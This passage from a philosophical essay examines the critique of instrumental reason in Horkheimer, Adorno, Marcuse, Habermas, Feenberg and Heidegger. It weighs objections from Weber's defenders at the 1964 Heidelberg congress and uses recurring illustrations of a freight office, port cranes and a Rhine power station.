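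This loss is real, but it concerns what people believe about reason, so it is narrower than "reason has become an instrument" suggests. Horkheimer's evidence for the change is that philosophers such as Bertrand Russell held that ethical judgements have no property analogous to truth, along with what he takes to be the opinions of "the average man". This is weak evidence that a whole civilization changed its outlook. He also doesn't show that the old belief restrained anybody. Its disappearance can help explain fascism only if it did, and by his own account privilege settled matters even when belief in objective reason was at its height. The people he can show to have lost something are critics and victims, who can no longer use an argument they once had.

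*The Concept of Enlightenment* contains two further versions of the story. In one sentence, Horkheimer and Adorno say that reason has fulfilled its "old ambition to be purely an instrument of purposes". Five pages later, they say that mind is becoming the instrument of power for which bourgeois philosophy had always mistaken it. In that version, the philosophers were wrong about the mind until society changed it to fit their description. All of these accounts end with reason as an instrument, but they differ about what it was before: a judge whom nobody obeyed, something that aspired to be a tool, or something that philosophers had misdescribed. The normative claim needs reason to have been a judge, because if reason had always aspired to be a tool, it would not be falling short of anything by becoming one.

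### The footnote on Weber

In the first note to *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer credits Weber and his followers with describing how bureaucracy spread and how a few groups came to monopolize knowledge, but he rejects Weber's philosophy. He argues that Weber, by holding that ultimate decisions are always irrational, left substantive rationality nothing to do except compare results with a standard already chosen. Substantive rationality therefore becomes another form of skill with means.

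This is a fair comment on Weber's definition. Two officials with rival standards could both rate the grain market in a famine accurately, and the definition would give no way to decide which standard is better.

So far the footnote clearly separates the two claims, but Horkheimer joins them again in two ways. Weber had described officials, files and firms. Horkheimer says that these descriptions illuminate "the transition from objective to subjective reason", and so turns a finding about administration into a finding about reason itself. A reader could accept every fact Weber reported about offices without agreeing that those facts show such a transition.

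Horkheimer also calls Weber's pessimism about rational insight "itself a stepping-stone" in the process by which philosophy and science gave up trying to define humanity's goal. He thus treats Weber's denial that reason can judge ends as evidence that people have stopped using it to judge them. This may well be right as intellectual history, but it doesn't show that Weber was mistaken, since a view can spread because of social decline and still be true. It is also a little too convenient, because Horkheimer could treat any future opponent as another symptom of that decline. To show that Weber was wrong, he needs an argument that skill with means fails by a standard its defenders already accept.

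### The self-defeat argument

Horkheimer never set out such an argument in steps, but the 1941 essay contains the materials for one:

1. People reason in order to preserve themselves.
2. In modern society, self-preservation has become the only end that their reasoning serves.
3. The same development has emptied the self that they were trying to preserve.
4. So their reasoning no longer achieves what it is for, and it fails by its own standard.

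This would meet Weber on his own ground, since his view allows that people can be irrational by frustrating their own aims.

The first premise looks conceptual, and Horkheimer speaks of an "age old definition" of reason in terms of self-preservation. As a definition it is wrong, because instrumental reason can serve any end. Horkheimer admits that Locke's definition names no external goal, but he replies that Locke only described procedures that suit whatever self-interest requires. He also stretches self-preservation to argue that a citizen who gives his life for the state can still be preserving himself, because the state guarantees his legacy and something of him survives in the property he leaves.

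A definition that broad seems to cover almost anything people do. Horkheimer makes one exception, for love. Romeo and Juliet protected neither themselves nor their community, and he sees the same loyalty in couples whom the Nazis punished for "polluting the race". He calls love the irreconcilable foe of the prevailing rationality. But lovers make plans too, and Juliet's sleeping potion was a means to an end. The first premise is more plausible as a historical claim that people in a competitive society use most of their reasoning to get by.

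The second premise is historical and much stronger. Horkheimer's explanation starts with the independent businessman, who had to plan decades ahead and for his heirs. Large combines then drove out small firms, and people who might once have owned one had to fit into teams, follow orders and react quickly. They no longer had the leisure to consider different possibilities. Under fascism the pressure to comply was enormous, and for a prisoner in a concentration camp, staying alive may really have been the only end left.

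Horkheimer then extends the point from the camps to ordinary life. He says that mass culture breaks down individuality everywhere, silently and mechanically, as the fascists did deliberately in the camps. This step most needs evidence, but he supplies impressions of schools, films and courtship. A factory worker who fears losing her job may also be bringing up children and singing in a choir, so "only" is too strong a word for most people outside the camps.

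The third premise combines a good conceptual point with a doubtful historical one. Horkheimer asks for whom an action can still be useful if a person is no longer aware of being the same individual over time. Saving money at thirty for use at seventy makes sense only if the saver regards the seventy-year-old as herself. One can accept that prudence would lose its point without memory and foresight without holding a theory of objective reason.

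The claim that this has happened is the doubtful part. Horkheimer ties the unity of the self to secure property and writes that "Slaves and paupers had no individuality." By that measure, most people in history never had a unified self, so they could not have lost one.

Horkheimer gave a more careful version five years later in *Reason Against Itself*, a lecture to the American Philosophical Association in December 1946. He again contrasts the family businessman, who had to think beyond his own lifetime, with the manager who replaced him. But he adds that people whose ancestors never had the chance to develop even the rudiments of individuality were now turning into miniature economic subjects, with interests of their own. He is describing individuality becoming more evenly spread, with gains for those who had least of it, more than individuality being lost.

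Even if all three premises were true in some sense, the conclusion would depend on a shift in the meaning of "self", like the earlier shift in "reason". In the first premise, preserving oneself means staying alive and provided for, while in the third, the self is a person with memories, a conscience and people she loves. If "self" has the first meaning throughout, the third premise is false, since Horkheimer and Adorno say in their preface that the economic apparatus provides for individuals better than ever before. If it has the second meaning throughout, the first premise means that people reason to protect a life they think worth living, so their reasoning was never blind to ends.

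A defender could reply that people started out with the richer aim and ended up with the barer one. That would be sad, but people who no longer want something don't fail by their own standard when they don't get it.

The best illustration of the argument has the same difficulty. In *The Concept of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno retell how Odysseus sails past the Sirens in the *Odyssey*, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax, orders them to row, and has himself tied to the mast, so that he alone hears the song but cannot act on it, like a man at a concert. Horkheimer and Adorno call this an allegory of the dialectic of enlightenment, and they say that the plan that saved Odysseus from death also denied him happiness.

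Odysseus's plan worked perfectly, however, and the ship got through. The story shows that he gave something up to survive. To say that he gave up too much, a reader has to weigh survival against the song, which requires a judgement about ends. The self-defeat argument was meant to let the critic avoid relying on such a judgement.

A simpler kind of self-defeat survives these objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people remake nature to preserve themselves, so if they destroy it, they destroy themselves too and fail even by the minimal standard of achieving their own end. The entry adds that Horkheimer made a similar observation in the 1930s but drew a different conclusion. Under capitalism, he said, each person looks after his own interests and nobody looks after the social conditions on which everyone's welfare depends. He called this irrational and thought a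 more rational organization of society could correct it, but by the 1940s he was blaming rationality itself.

The earlier diagnosis fits this kind of case better. When fishing fleets empty a sea, every captain may have reasoned well about his own catch. The fleets lacked an agreement to limit fishing, and designing one would take a lot of skill at instrumental reasoning.

### Habermas's objection

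If rationality itself is to blame, Horkheimer and Adorno's argument seems to undermine itself, because they used rationality to make it. Habermas accuses them of a *performative contradiction*, in which what a person asserts conflicts with the act of asserting it, as when someone says aloud "I am not speaking". In *The Entwinement of Myth and Enlightenment* (1982), he calls *Dialectic of Enlightenment* their "blackest, most nihilistic book". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names him as the most famous proponent of the view that their critique is so total that reason can no longer be used to criticize society.

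The objection is a dilemma. If all reasoning is an instrument of domination, so is the reasoning in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, and readers have no more cause to trust it than anything else. But if some reasoning is not an instrument of domination, the fault does not lie in reason itself.

Horkheimer and Adorno anticipated this problem. In the preface they call the self-destruction of enlightenment an *aporia*, a difficulty with no evident way out. They also admit to a *petitio principii* (assuming what one ought to prove), since they assume that freedom in society is inseparable from enlightened thinking, even though the concept of that thinking contains the germ of the regression they describe. They are honest about the difficulty, but they have not yet explained how their critique can rely on the thinking it undermines.

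The force of Habermas's objection that the critique contradicts itself depends on how total the critique is, and Horkheimer and Adorno waver on this. They write that "Enlightenment is totalitarian", and that a tendency toward self-destruction has been inherent in rationality "from the first". They also write that thought is a servant "which the master cannot control at will". Habermas is right about the first two statements. But the contradiction arises only for a critic who claims that all reasoning is blind to ends. Someone who claims only that such reasoning is dominant can still use other reasoning to criticize it.

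### Is the slide deliberate?

One defence is that Horkheimer and Adorno were practising *immanent critique*, the criticism of a practice or idea by standards it already contains. *The Concept of Enlightenment* opens by saying that enlightenment has always aimed to free people from fear and make them masters, but that the fully enlightened world is a calamity. They need no standard of their own, because they judge enlightenment by its own aims. They can also use the reasoning they attack without being inconsistent, just as a mathematician can assume a proposition in order to derive a contradiction from it.

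Horkheimer gives the clearest worked example in his 1946 lecture, where he quotes two statements by Voltaire. In the first, Voltaire says that the true philosophy consists of well-observed physics, the professions and industry. In the second, he says that God gave human beings a universal principle of reason, just as God gave birds feathers. Voltaire found this principle at work in justice and pity. Horkheimer argues that nobody can hold both views for long, because testing beliefs against observation eliminates belief in universal moral principles just as it eliminates belief in demons.

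The word "reason" does change its sense here, but Voltaire changes it, and Horkheimer is objecting to that change. Horkheimer argues that a method which is good at prediction and control does not support the judgement of ends that Voltaire expected to go with it, and this argument passes the substitution test. Against Voltaire, then, the slide between senses is a method, because Horkheimer reproduces his opponent's ambiguity to expose it.

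However, the method works only against people who made both promises, and Weber never promised that science would establish a moral law. It also doesn't establish which promise to give up. A positivist, who counts only observation and logic as sources of knowledge, can drop the moral law and remain consistent. Horkheimer wants to keep some judgement of ends, but he rules out the obvious source, saying that there is "no intellectual way back" to the old metaphysics. He thinks that attempts to revive it produce fanaticism. He suggests that reason can recover only if it can explain how it became a mere tool of self-preservation, but such an explanation would not guarantee recovery.

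The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) defends the more hopeful view that Horkheimer and Adorno did deliver the positive concept of enlightenment they said they were preparing. But it relies on a dialectical way of thinking that, as its author admits, it does not fully defend. A reader who doubts that skill and judgement form a single capacity will probably have the same doubt about the dialectic.

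### Is the damage social?

Axel Honneth, a later director of the Institute of Social Research, offers a different defence in *A Social Pathology of Reason*. He says that critical theorists from Horkheimer to Habermas share a thesis that goes back to Hegel, that people have already developed more rationality than their society lets them put into practice. These theorists blame the way society is organized under capitalism. The damage makes people suffer, which gives them an interest in a cure. Honneth compares these people to Freud's neurotic patients, who must get well by using the same rational powers that their illness impairs. This is possible because society has distorted those powers without entirely removing them.

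If this is right, Habermas's dilemma loses its force, because critics can reason with the rational capacities they still have. Honneth's thesis also connects the two claims. If people always suffer when they lose the use of their rational capacities, then a description of institutions that restrict those capacities also describes a harm.

The text gives this reading some support. In *The Concept of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno say that the fault lies in "a social context which induces blindness", not in technology as such. Their remark that self-destruction was inherent in rationality "from the first" seems to count against the reading, but they also trace the division between those who command and those who labour back to the first settled landowners, so a social cause could be as old as Homer. If the cause is that old, there is hardly any society without it to use for comparison,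 and so no good way to find out whether removing it would repair reason.

Horkheimer and Adorno also argue that those who dominate cannot keep thought entirely to themselves. The instruments of power, such as language, weapons and machines, work only if many people can use them, and Horkheimer and Adorno see an implicit criticism of domination in this general usefulness. Suppose the owner of the freight office draws up detailed rate tables to check on his clerks. The clerks must be able to read the tables, and one of them may notice that the owner has been overcharging small customers. She can hold him to the rates because they apply to everybody.

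This is the closest Horkheimer and Adorno come to showing that skill with means and judgement of ends belong together, which they assume when they move from one claim to the other. It shows that people can use a tool of control to expose favouritism. But the owner and all his clerks could read the same tables, charge every customer fairly, and still ship the land mines.

Honneth acknowledges problems with his own defence. He concedes that in this tradition the boundary between description and prescription seems to blur. He calls it a "risky assumption" that people who suffer from damaged reason will be open to a rational explanation of their suffering. He also thinks that people in capitalist economies behave in too many different ways for a theorist to attribute all their attitudes to instrumental rationality.

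The contented specialist poses a further difficulty because he does not appear to suffer. Horkheimer, as Honneth notes, often wrote as if an observer could attribute suffering to people objectively. A theorist could then say that the specialist suffers without feeling it, but that would be the theorist's own verdict on the man's life, and the argument from description to evaluation would assume an evaluation from the start. The defence is much stronger if "suffering" means something that people feel and can report. The slide then becomes a hypothesis that someone could investigate, namely that people feel the loss when institutions leave them no room to judge ends. This is the most useful of the defences, but it supports only the mildest version of the normative claim, in which skill with means is a sound part of reason and society gives people too little chance to use the rest.

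### Does the book disclose rather than prove?

A last group of defenders, which also includes Honneth, says that Horkheimer and Adorno practised *disclosive critique*, redescribing familiar life, often with wild exaggeration, until readers could see it differently. For example, they describe Odysseus as a landowner enjoying a concert while his employees row. On this view, they were not trying to prove anything in the usual way, so critics cannot fault a sentence such as "Enlightenment is totalitarian" as a false premise.

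Freyenhagen (2025), in *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, complains that a picture of the book has long eclipsed the book itself. In that picture, the style is a beautiful shell that hides a contradiction, and readers should throw it away to get at the content. He instead stresses the transformative experience that readers can have. Pickford (2025), in *Reason and Self-Reflection in Dialectic of Enlightenment*, criticises both Habermas's charge and the disclosive reading. He argues that the charge relies on one particular understanding of what it is to exercise reason. He also argues that the disclosive reading leaves obscure how the book carries out the self-reflection that Horkheimer and Adorno keep demanding of reason, and how anyone could express what the book discloses in judgements that might be true.

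The second problem is more serious for the slide. A reader who suddenly sees her office as a ship full of deaf rowers has learned what to look for, but she still has to find out whether it is there. If the slide works by disclosure, then, it can help start an inquiry but can't serve as a premise. Horkheimer and Adorno also wanted more than disclosure. They say in the preface that they have shown the cause of enlightenment's relapse into mythology, which is a claim that could be false.

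## Is technical rationality neutral, or a form of domination?

Herbert Marcuse gave two different answers. In 1941 he thought people could use modern techniques for freedom or for oppression. By 1964 he thought control was a purpose built into the techniques themselves. His later answer changes the subject of the critique from reasoning that takes no account of ends to reasoning with a built-in end that the people who use it may not notice.

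Jürgen Habermas rejected the later answer. He argued that technical reasoning is a permanent and legitimate part of human life, and that it does harm only when it spreads into matters that people need to settle by agreement. This let him keep much of the claim about institutions while giving up the claim that skill in choosing means is not reason.

### What Marcuse thought in 1941

Marcuse (1941), in *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology*, distinguishes *technics*, the machinery of industry, transport and communication, from *technology*, the whole social process in which people build machines, run them and decide what to use them for. Technics by itself, he writes, "can promote authoritarianism as well as liberty". His example of authoritarianism is Nazi Germany, where officials applied the standards of efficient industry to propaganda, the training of the young and the organization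 of terror. But he thinks mechanization could reduce toil and end scarcity, and he warns that programmes hostile to technology help those who want to keep people in need.

Marcuse worried about a change in how people reason. Early middle-class thinkers had believed that a rational individual tests society's rules by his own judgement. Then large firms drove out independent owners, and people came to count as rational if they did an assigned job efficiently. Marcuse calls this outlook *technological rationality*. Under it, a person is free only to choose the best means to "a goal which he did not set". This outlook is very close to ends-blind rationality.

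Marcuse illustrates it with a driver on a long trip. The driver takes his route from a highway map, admires the view when signs prompt him to, and stops for a drink when advertisements do. He is safe and comfortable, he gets what he wants, and he would be a crank to refuse. His reasoning is sound, but he makes very few of the decisions, and Marcuse even allows that others may have done his thinking better than he would have.

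Marcuse contrasts this outlook with *critical rationality*, which judges a society by the principles it professes. He doesn't treat the two as fixed opposites. The idea that everyone has inalienable rights began as a criticism of power, but powerful firms later used it. Labour movements first opposed the industrial system, but their leaders came to run large organizations that depended on it.

His remedy was democratic reform. He thought work had become so standardized that most people could learn most jobs, and that the gap between experts and everyone else persisted more because of unequal power than unequal ability. A public bureaucracy under democratic control could help close it.

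Signs of his later view already appear, however. The engineer Frederick W. Taylor had claimed that exact measurement of work would replace the arbitrary power of employers with natural law. Marcuse replied that "scientific management" had become a very profitable means of autocracy. He also wrote that the rationality of the machine process has "a definite social content", because under existing ownership the technically expedient course is also the profitable one.

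### The argument against Weber

In 1964, a hundred years after Weber's birth, German sociologists devoted their congress in Heidelberg to his work, and Marcuse lectured there on industrialization and capitalism. *Negations* (Marcuse, 1968) contains a revised version of the lecture.

He starts from Weber's formal rationality, the degree to which calculation governs action. The concept doesn't specify what the calculation is for or whose lives it affects. In Weber's account of capitalism, two historical facts determine both. Firms meet people's needs only when they expect a private profit, and most people own no means of production, so they have to sell their labour.

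Marcuse then argues that Weber mistook these facts for technical necessities. A fully planned economy, in which officials calculated how to provide for every need, would seem more formally rational than a capitalist one. Weber still thought such planning backward or unworkable, and Marcuse attributes this to Weber's belief that modern industry needs an entrepreneur with personal authority over the workers. Marcuse concludes that Weber's analysis "was not sufficiently value-free", since Weber had put capitalist values into a definition that was supposed to be neutral.

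This is a good criticism, but Marcuse does not consider Weber's reply. Weber held that exact calculation depends on competitive prices. If he was right, the planners of a planned economy would have plenty of numbers but could trust few of them. Marcuse's argument about the workers is stronger, since Weber himself did not explain the owners' command over them by efficiency alone.

Marcuse then says that an administration is a means, and that "there is no such thing as a means 'as such'". Somebody has to give officials their aims. If rationality exists only in the administration, whoever directs it must be irrational, and Marcuse thinks this is why Weber's theory ends in *charisma*, the authority of a leader whose followers believe he has exceptional gifts. But "irrational" here means only that the leader's aims do not come from administrative rules, so he could still have excellent reasons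 for them.

Marcuse also objects that Weber treats as fate the coming "shell of bondage", an image much like the iron cage. He asks, "Who decrees the fate?" and argues that societies can industrialize in different ways and for different purposes. Even if large-scale industry must separate workers from ownership of their tools, he says, it need not keep them in bondage.

Marcuse then makes the lecture's best-known claim, that the concept of technical reason is "perhaps ideological" because technology itself, and not only its uses, is domination of nature and of people. He argues that interests in control "enter the very construction of the technical apparatus". In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he omits the "perhaps" and writes that nobody can still maintain the traditional idea that technology is neutral.

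The earlier steps don't establish this. Every means serves some end, but it doesn't follow that every means serves the same end. People always use the clerks' rate tables to ship something, but the tables are as useful to the insulin maker as to the arms dealer. To show that a technique favours control, Marcuse would have to look at how people designed it.

### What changes if the end is concealed?

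Suppose the owner of the freight office buys a new dispatch system. Each clerk now sees only one leg of a journey, and only the owner sees the whole route. He tells the clerks that this prevents mistakes, but he ordered the system after they threatened to strike, because a clerk who knows only one leg is easy to replace. Deliveries now take slightly longer.

The clerks still do not assess the ends they serve, but now the owner has chosen an end and had the designers build it into the system. A critic who wants to improve this office has to expose the owner's purpose and contest it. Reminding everyone to think about ends would not be enough, because the owner has already thought about them carefully.

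Whether the new system is effective also depends on the purpose it is judged against. It is a small failure as a way of moving cargo, but it may be a great success as a way of weakening the clerks. A critic who calls technical rationality effective therefore has to specify what it is effective at doing.

The normative claim changes most. If the complaint is that technical reasoning leaves out ends, the remedy is to add judgement of ends. If the complaint is instead that it always includes the same end, then it does not lack ends. Marcuse wants to make both complaints, but they are consistent only if they apply to different people, such as clerks who do not ask what their work is for and owners who do not tell them.

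Marcuse is also unclear about how deeply the purpose of control is built into technology. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, finds two independent lines of thought in his work. One comes from Marx and says that people under capitalism have adapted technology to capitalist needs. The other says that technical reason is in its essence suited to domination, under any economic system. This second line is closer to Heidegger, with whom Marcuse had studied.

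The Marxist line fits better with the end of the lecture, where Marcuse says that people can change technical reason "in its very structure" and that it can become "the technique of liberation". If control is only a feature of the designs that owners have chosen, other people could choose different designs. But it is hard to see what would be left of technical reason after such a change if control were its essence.

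### Is an efficient society irrational?

Marcuse also makes the more familiar, and serious, charge that modern society is irrational because it uses its great productive skill to make things that may kill people. In the lecture he writes that under capitalism "irrationality becomes reason", and he explains both words. By "reason" he means growing productivity and control of nature. He calls this irrational because the same productivity becomes destructive, above all in preparations for nuclear war. Since he separates the two senses, the phrase is neither a real paradox nor another case of the slide.

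In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse calls advanced industrial society "irrational as a whole", and he is unusually open about the value judgements behind this claim. He assumes that human life is worth living, or that people can and ought to make it so. He also assumes that a given society has particular ways of improving life, which an investigator can identify from its actual resources. He says that rejecting the first assumption would be "perfectly logical".

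This meets Weber's demand that anyone who calls something irrational should say from what point of view. It also limits what the verdict can prove. If someone can reject the standpoint without making a logical mistake, then a society can fail by that standpoint without failing by the standard of reason alone. In practice this may not weaken Marcuse's argument much, since hardly anyone thinks it doesn't matter whether life is worth living. His factual assumption is more open to dispute. He describes his account of modern society as a projection of tendencies, with "some hypotheses, nothing more", and rarely gives specific references.

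### The replies at Heidelberg

Weippert, Bendix and colleagues (1965) responded right after the lecture, in *Diskussion zum Thema*. They mostly defended Weber, and Marcuse spoke last.

Marcuse had said that the scientifically organized destruction of human beings was implicit in Weber's concepts. The sociologist Reinhard Bendix replied that the same method could find Stalin's terror implicit in Marx. He rejected both conclusions, because he doubted that any idea is safe from misuse and denied that an idea's origin or misuse settles its worth. He also asked what social standpoint Marcuse's own critique came from, if Weber's concept of reason was "bourgeois".

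Bendix also objected to Marcuse's picture of bureaucracy as a flawless impersonal machine. Weber's definition is an ideal type, which is a research tool, and treating it as a forecast mistakes it for a description of real ministries, where officials constantly quarrel over who is responsible for what. Bendix admitted that Weber sometimes made this mistake himself.

These are strong points against Marcuse's historical account, but they don't affect his best criticism, which is that Weber put private enterprise into his definition of formal rationality. Whether he did depends on what the definition contains, not on where it came from or who misused it.

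Richard Behrendt came closer to answering that criticism. He argued that any developing economy needs formal rationality, whoever owns the factories, and that nearly fifty years of Soviet experience had confirmed this. Who rules and who benefits is then left to politics. His argument is awkward for both Weber and Marcuse. If Soviet planners also needed exact calculation, it is not confined to private enterprise, as Weber tended to suggest it was. And if such different rulers can use the same methods of calculation, the methods alone do not determine who benefits from them.

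Benjamin Nelson, an American sociologist, attacked the idea that control is the essence of technical reason. He said that some kind of rational calculation arises wherever people must divide scarce resources among competing uses, and that equating mathematics with domination misrepresents history. A doctor who calculates a dose is trying to control a disease, but it would be strange to say she therefore dominates the patient. Nelson was less fair in suggesting that the alternatives to a rational calculus were decrees, bayonets and chaos, since Marcuse had not proposed to stop calculating.

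The French sociologist Georges Friedmann was more sympathetic. He described how modern industry separates the people who plan work from those who carry it out, and said the most developed socialist countries had the same separation. Advanced technology may require it, or socialist managers may have copied capitalist factories. Friedmann added that managers had divided jobs so finely that the returns were diminishing. If so, the pursuit of efficiency can't fully explain what they did. They may have miscalculated, or wanted obedient workers as well as output.

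The historian Wolfgang Mommsen discussed only Weber's politics. He denied that Weber had sided with the extreme right during the German revolution of 1918–19, a point that affects Weber's reputation but not the argument about reason.

Georg Weippert, who chaired the session, said that Weber, in accepting the advance of rationalization, was acknowledging a fact and not approving of it. But Weippert conceded that accepting rationalization is a choice for anyone who believes people can fundamentally change their society at any time. As his remarks show, the two sides disagreed largely about whether industrial societies could have organized themselves differently, and defining "rationality" cannot settle that.

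Marcuse returned to definitions anyway in his closing words. Behrendt had said that rationality would remain, and Marcuse answered that he wished it would. He said that what people now call rationality is either not yet rationality or so mixed with irrational elements that people still have to restore it. The first alternative is the strongest form of the normative claim and the second is the mildest, and he did not choose between them. He also said that thinking that accepts existing conditions as unavoidable from the outset is no longer thinking. That would be a fair complaint against someone who refused to look at evidence, but a sociologist who concluded after years of studying the evidence that some hierarchy is unavoidable would still have been thinking, even if she was wrong.

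### Habermas's answer in 1968

Habermas wrote "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968) for Marcuse's seventieth birthday. It opens with Marcuse's attempt to show that Weber's formal concept of rationality has a definite content, and in it Habermas disagrees with Marcuse about technology.

Marcuse had hoped for a new science and technology that would treat nature as a partner instead of as raw material. Habermas asked what could replace existing technology. He drew on the anthropologist Arnold Gehlen's observation that people have gradually transferred the functions of their bodies to tools, first the movements of hands and legs, then muscular energy, the senses and finally the brain's control. Tools extend what Habermas calls *purposive-rational action*, in which a person chooses means to a goal and corrects them by their results. People will need to act this way as long as they have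 to work to live. Habermas therefore concluded that technology, if it is a project at all, is a lasting project of the human species that no revolution could end.

This is a good answer to the view that technical reason is essentially domination, but a weaker one to the view that capitalists have shaped the technology we happen to have. Gehlen's sequence fits many different machines equally well, and people who need looms may not need looms that only a foreman can stop.

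Habermas instead located the trouble in the belief that expertise can take the place of a public decision. Besides working on nature, people live together under norms, and they have to settle among themselves which norms to accept. A technocrat treats such questions as problems for experts. If the citizens of the port ask whether land mines should pass through their harbour, a report on the cheapest route does not settle the question. In a lecture in Yugoslavia the same year, Habermas was concerned with science and technology as a "glassy background ideology". On this view, the ideology lies in that belief rather than in the machines themselves.

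Not everyone on the left welcomed Habermas's position. The sociologist Ben Agger concluded that it implied political reformism and that Marcuse was closer to Marx. He is probably right, but this counts against Habermas only for readers who already think reform is not enough.

### One part of reason taken for the whole

Habermas developed his answer in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). Iijima (2025) argues in *Habermas' Critique of Marcuse and the Communicative Turn* that the book grew partly out of Habermas's criticism of Marcuse, and that this criticism was an attempt to rescue Marcuse's theory.

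Communicative action is action that people coordinate by reaching an understanding with one another. Each may ask the others for reasons and question whether what they say is true, right and sincere.

Money and administrative power let people coordinate without any such understanding. A customer can buy bread without persuading the baker to part with it, and a tax office can threaten a fine without convincing anyone that the tax is just. Habermas regards this as an achievement, since a large society could not function if people had to discuss every purchase. The damage begins when payments and orders displace agreement in areas that depend on it, such as bringing up children, schooling and public debate. He calls this the *colonization of the lifeworld*. The *lifeworld* is the shared background of culture, norms and relationships that people rely on to understand each other.

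Suppose the port authority pays every household near the harbour 500 euros a year to stop objecting to the shipment of land mines. The protests end, and the arrangement may suit everybody involved, but nobody has answered whether the port should ship the mines.

Habermas keeps a version of the descriptive claim and makes it more precise. Calculation and administration work, and he says where their dominance does harm. Researchers can investigate whether payments and regulations are replacing discussion in schools or families, and what happens when they do.

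Habermas also changes the normative claim. He counts skill with means as part of reason, together with reasoning about what is right and the ability to express oneself truthfully and judge such expressions. In his view, modern societies have developed skill with means much further than the other parts and often mistake it for all of reason. The criticism therefore changes from "not reason" to "one part of reason taken for the whole". This passes the substitution test because skill with means keeps its own name throughout, and the error is to treat it as judgement of ends as well. It also lets Habermas use reason to criticize society, which he accused Horkheimer and Adorno of making impossible.

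The two claims are now separate, but the diagnosis still needs a premise to connect them, namely that certain areas of life require agreement. This premise is persuasive for beliefs. A teacher can pay a pupil to recite that slavery was wrong, but the payment gives the pupil no reason to believe it. It is harder to tell which other areas require agreement. A couple who stop arguing about housework and hire a cleaner have replaced agreement with money, and their family may be better off.

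### What does Habermas leave out?

Foster objects that Habermas weakens the concept of instrumental reason as a tool of criticism. Horkheimer and Marcuse, for example, could criticize a factory for what it did to the people inside it. If technical reasoning is legitimate in production, then Habermas seems able to object only when factory methods spread to places like schools. He can still ask whether workers had a fair say in the laws that govern their employment, but that question doesn't address how managers design the work.

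Another reason to think the concept has lost some of its force is that money and power can steer people however well they reason about ends, as market pressure steers the manager in Taylor's example. The market coordinates what people do without anyone judging the outcome, and that blindness is not a defect in anyone's thinking. Habermas's account of this may be more accurate than Horkheimer's, but much of it is no longer about instrumental reason.

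Feenberg makes a different objection, that technical designs embody social choices. Habermas overlooks these choices because he treats technology as neutral as long as it stays within its proper sphere. A manufacturer can put a warning sign on a machine, or build it so that it will not start until the guard is closed. Both machines do the same job, but the second makes safety part of the design instead of leaving it to the worker.

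Such choices are easy to overlook. Suppose a port can buy either of two cranes, which each move thirty containers an hour at the same cost. One lets the driver set the pace, and the other lets a supervisor set it from a control room. If the port buys the second crane, efficiency cannot explain why, and it is reasonable to ask whether the owners wanted more control over the drivers.

Even when one design is cheaper, the efficient choice depends on which costs people count. Suppose the cheaper crane saves the port 10,000 euros a year but causes injuries that cost the dockers 15,000 euros in lost wages. It is the efficient choice if the dockers bear that loss. If a new law makes the port pay, the safer crane becomes the efficient one. An engineer who calculates correctly will therefore recommend a different crane after the law changes, even though the machines are the same.

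Feenberg keeps Marcuse's insight that a purpose can shape how a machine is built, but he doesn't claim that the same purpose shapes every machine. His approach also lets critics investigate which designs were available, who chose between them and who was worse off as a result. They might find that the port bought one crane to discipline its drivers and another because it was the only model that would fit on the quay.

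## Does Heidegger deny that calculation is thinking?

Martin Heidegger does not deny that calculation is thinking in the ordinary sense. In 1955 he told an audience in his home town that calculation is one of two kinds of thinking and that people need both. This is consistent with his telling students in 1951 that science does not think, because he was then using "think" in a narrow sense of his own.

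Heidegger's complaint is about how things look to the people choosing, which he believes comes before any choice of means or ends. Horkheimer makes a different complaint, that modern people reason well about means and have given up judging ends.

### Correct but not yet true

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger calls the common definition of technology, as a means to an end and a human activity, "uncannily correct", since it fits a radar station as well as a weather vane. He calls a definition correct if it picks out a real feature of the thing, but true only if it uncovers what the thing essentially is.

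To get from the correct to the true, Heidegger asks what a means is. A means brings about a result, so the question is about causes. His example is a silver chalice, to which philosophers traditionally gave four causes: the silver, the shape, the religious rite it serves, and the silversmith. Modern people tend to count only the silversmith, because only he produces an effect. Heidegger claims that the Greeks did not think of causes as producing effects. For them, all four were together responsible for the chalice's coming into view, ready for use. He calls this *revealing* and concludes that technology is at bottom a way of revealing things.

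The appeal to Greek thought is the weakest part of Heidegger's argument. Even if he is right about what Aristotle meant by a cause, that doesn't settle what a means is. But his conclusion can be supported without it. A forester has to see trees as timber before he can compare saws, and someone who regarded the trees as the home of a god would have no use for the comparison. Any reasoning about means relies on a prior sense of what the available things are, and the usual definition of technology leaves that out.

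### The power station on the Rhine

Heidegger thinks modern technology reveals things in its own way. He contrasts a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine with the old wooden bridge that joined the river's banks for hundreds of years. The plant makes the Rhine supply pressure to turn turbines, which drive machines that generate current, and a network of cables distributes the current. The river is now a supplier of water power, and Heidegger says it gets this character from the power station.

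Heidegger calls whatever stands by for further use in this way *standing-reserve*. An airliner waiting on the runway is standing-reserve because every part of it has to be ready for take-off. *Enframing* is his name for the way of revealing in which everything shows up as standing-reserve. The German word, *Gestell*, ordinarily means a frame or rack. Enframing is neither a machine nor an attitude that somebody decided to adopt. People build the dams and give the orders, but in Heidegger's view they do not control how things show up to them.

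Heidegger describes a chain of means that keeps going, whereas the usual definition suggests that it ends somewhere, such as at a lamp to read by. Coal stands ready to give heat, the heat makes steam, and the steam keeps a factory running. A forester measures felled trees on the path his grandfather walked, but he now works for a timber industry that supplies paper to newspapers, which supply the public with opinions. People become part of the stock too, and Heidegger cites talk of "human resources" and of a clinic's supply of patients. He adds that people never become merely stock, since they also do the ordering.

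### Why better ends would not help

Suppose the citizens along the Rhine take over the plant and elect a board to decide its purpose. The board reasons carefully and in public. It gives hospitals priority, lowers the price for poor households, builds a channel for salmon and protects ten kilometres of the river for their beauty. The board is judging ends, which the clerks in the blind freight office never do. But the river still appears in its plan as a number of megawatts, fish and visitors a year.

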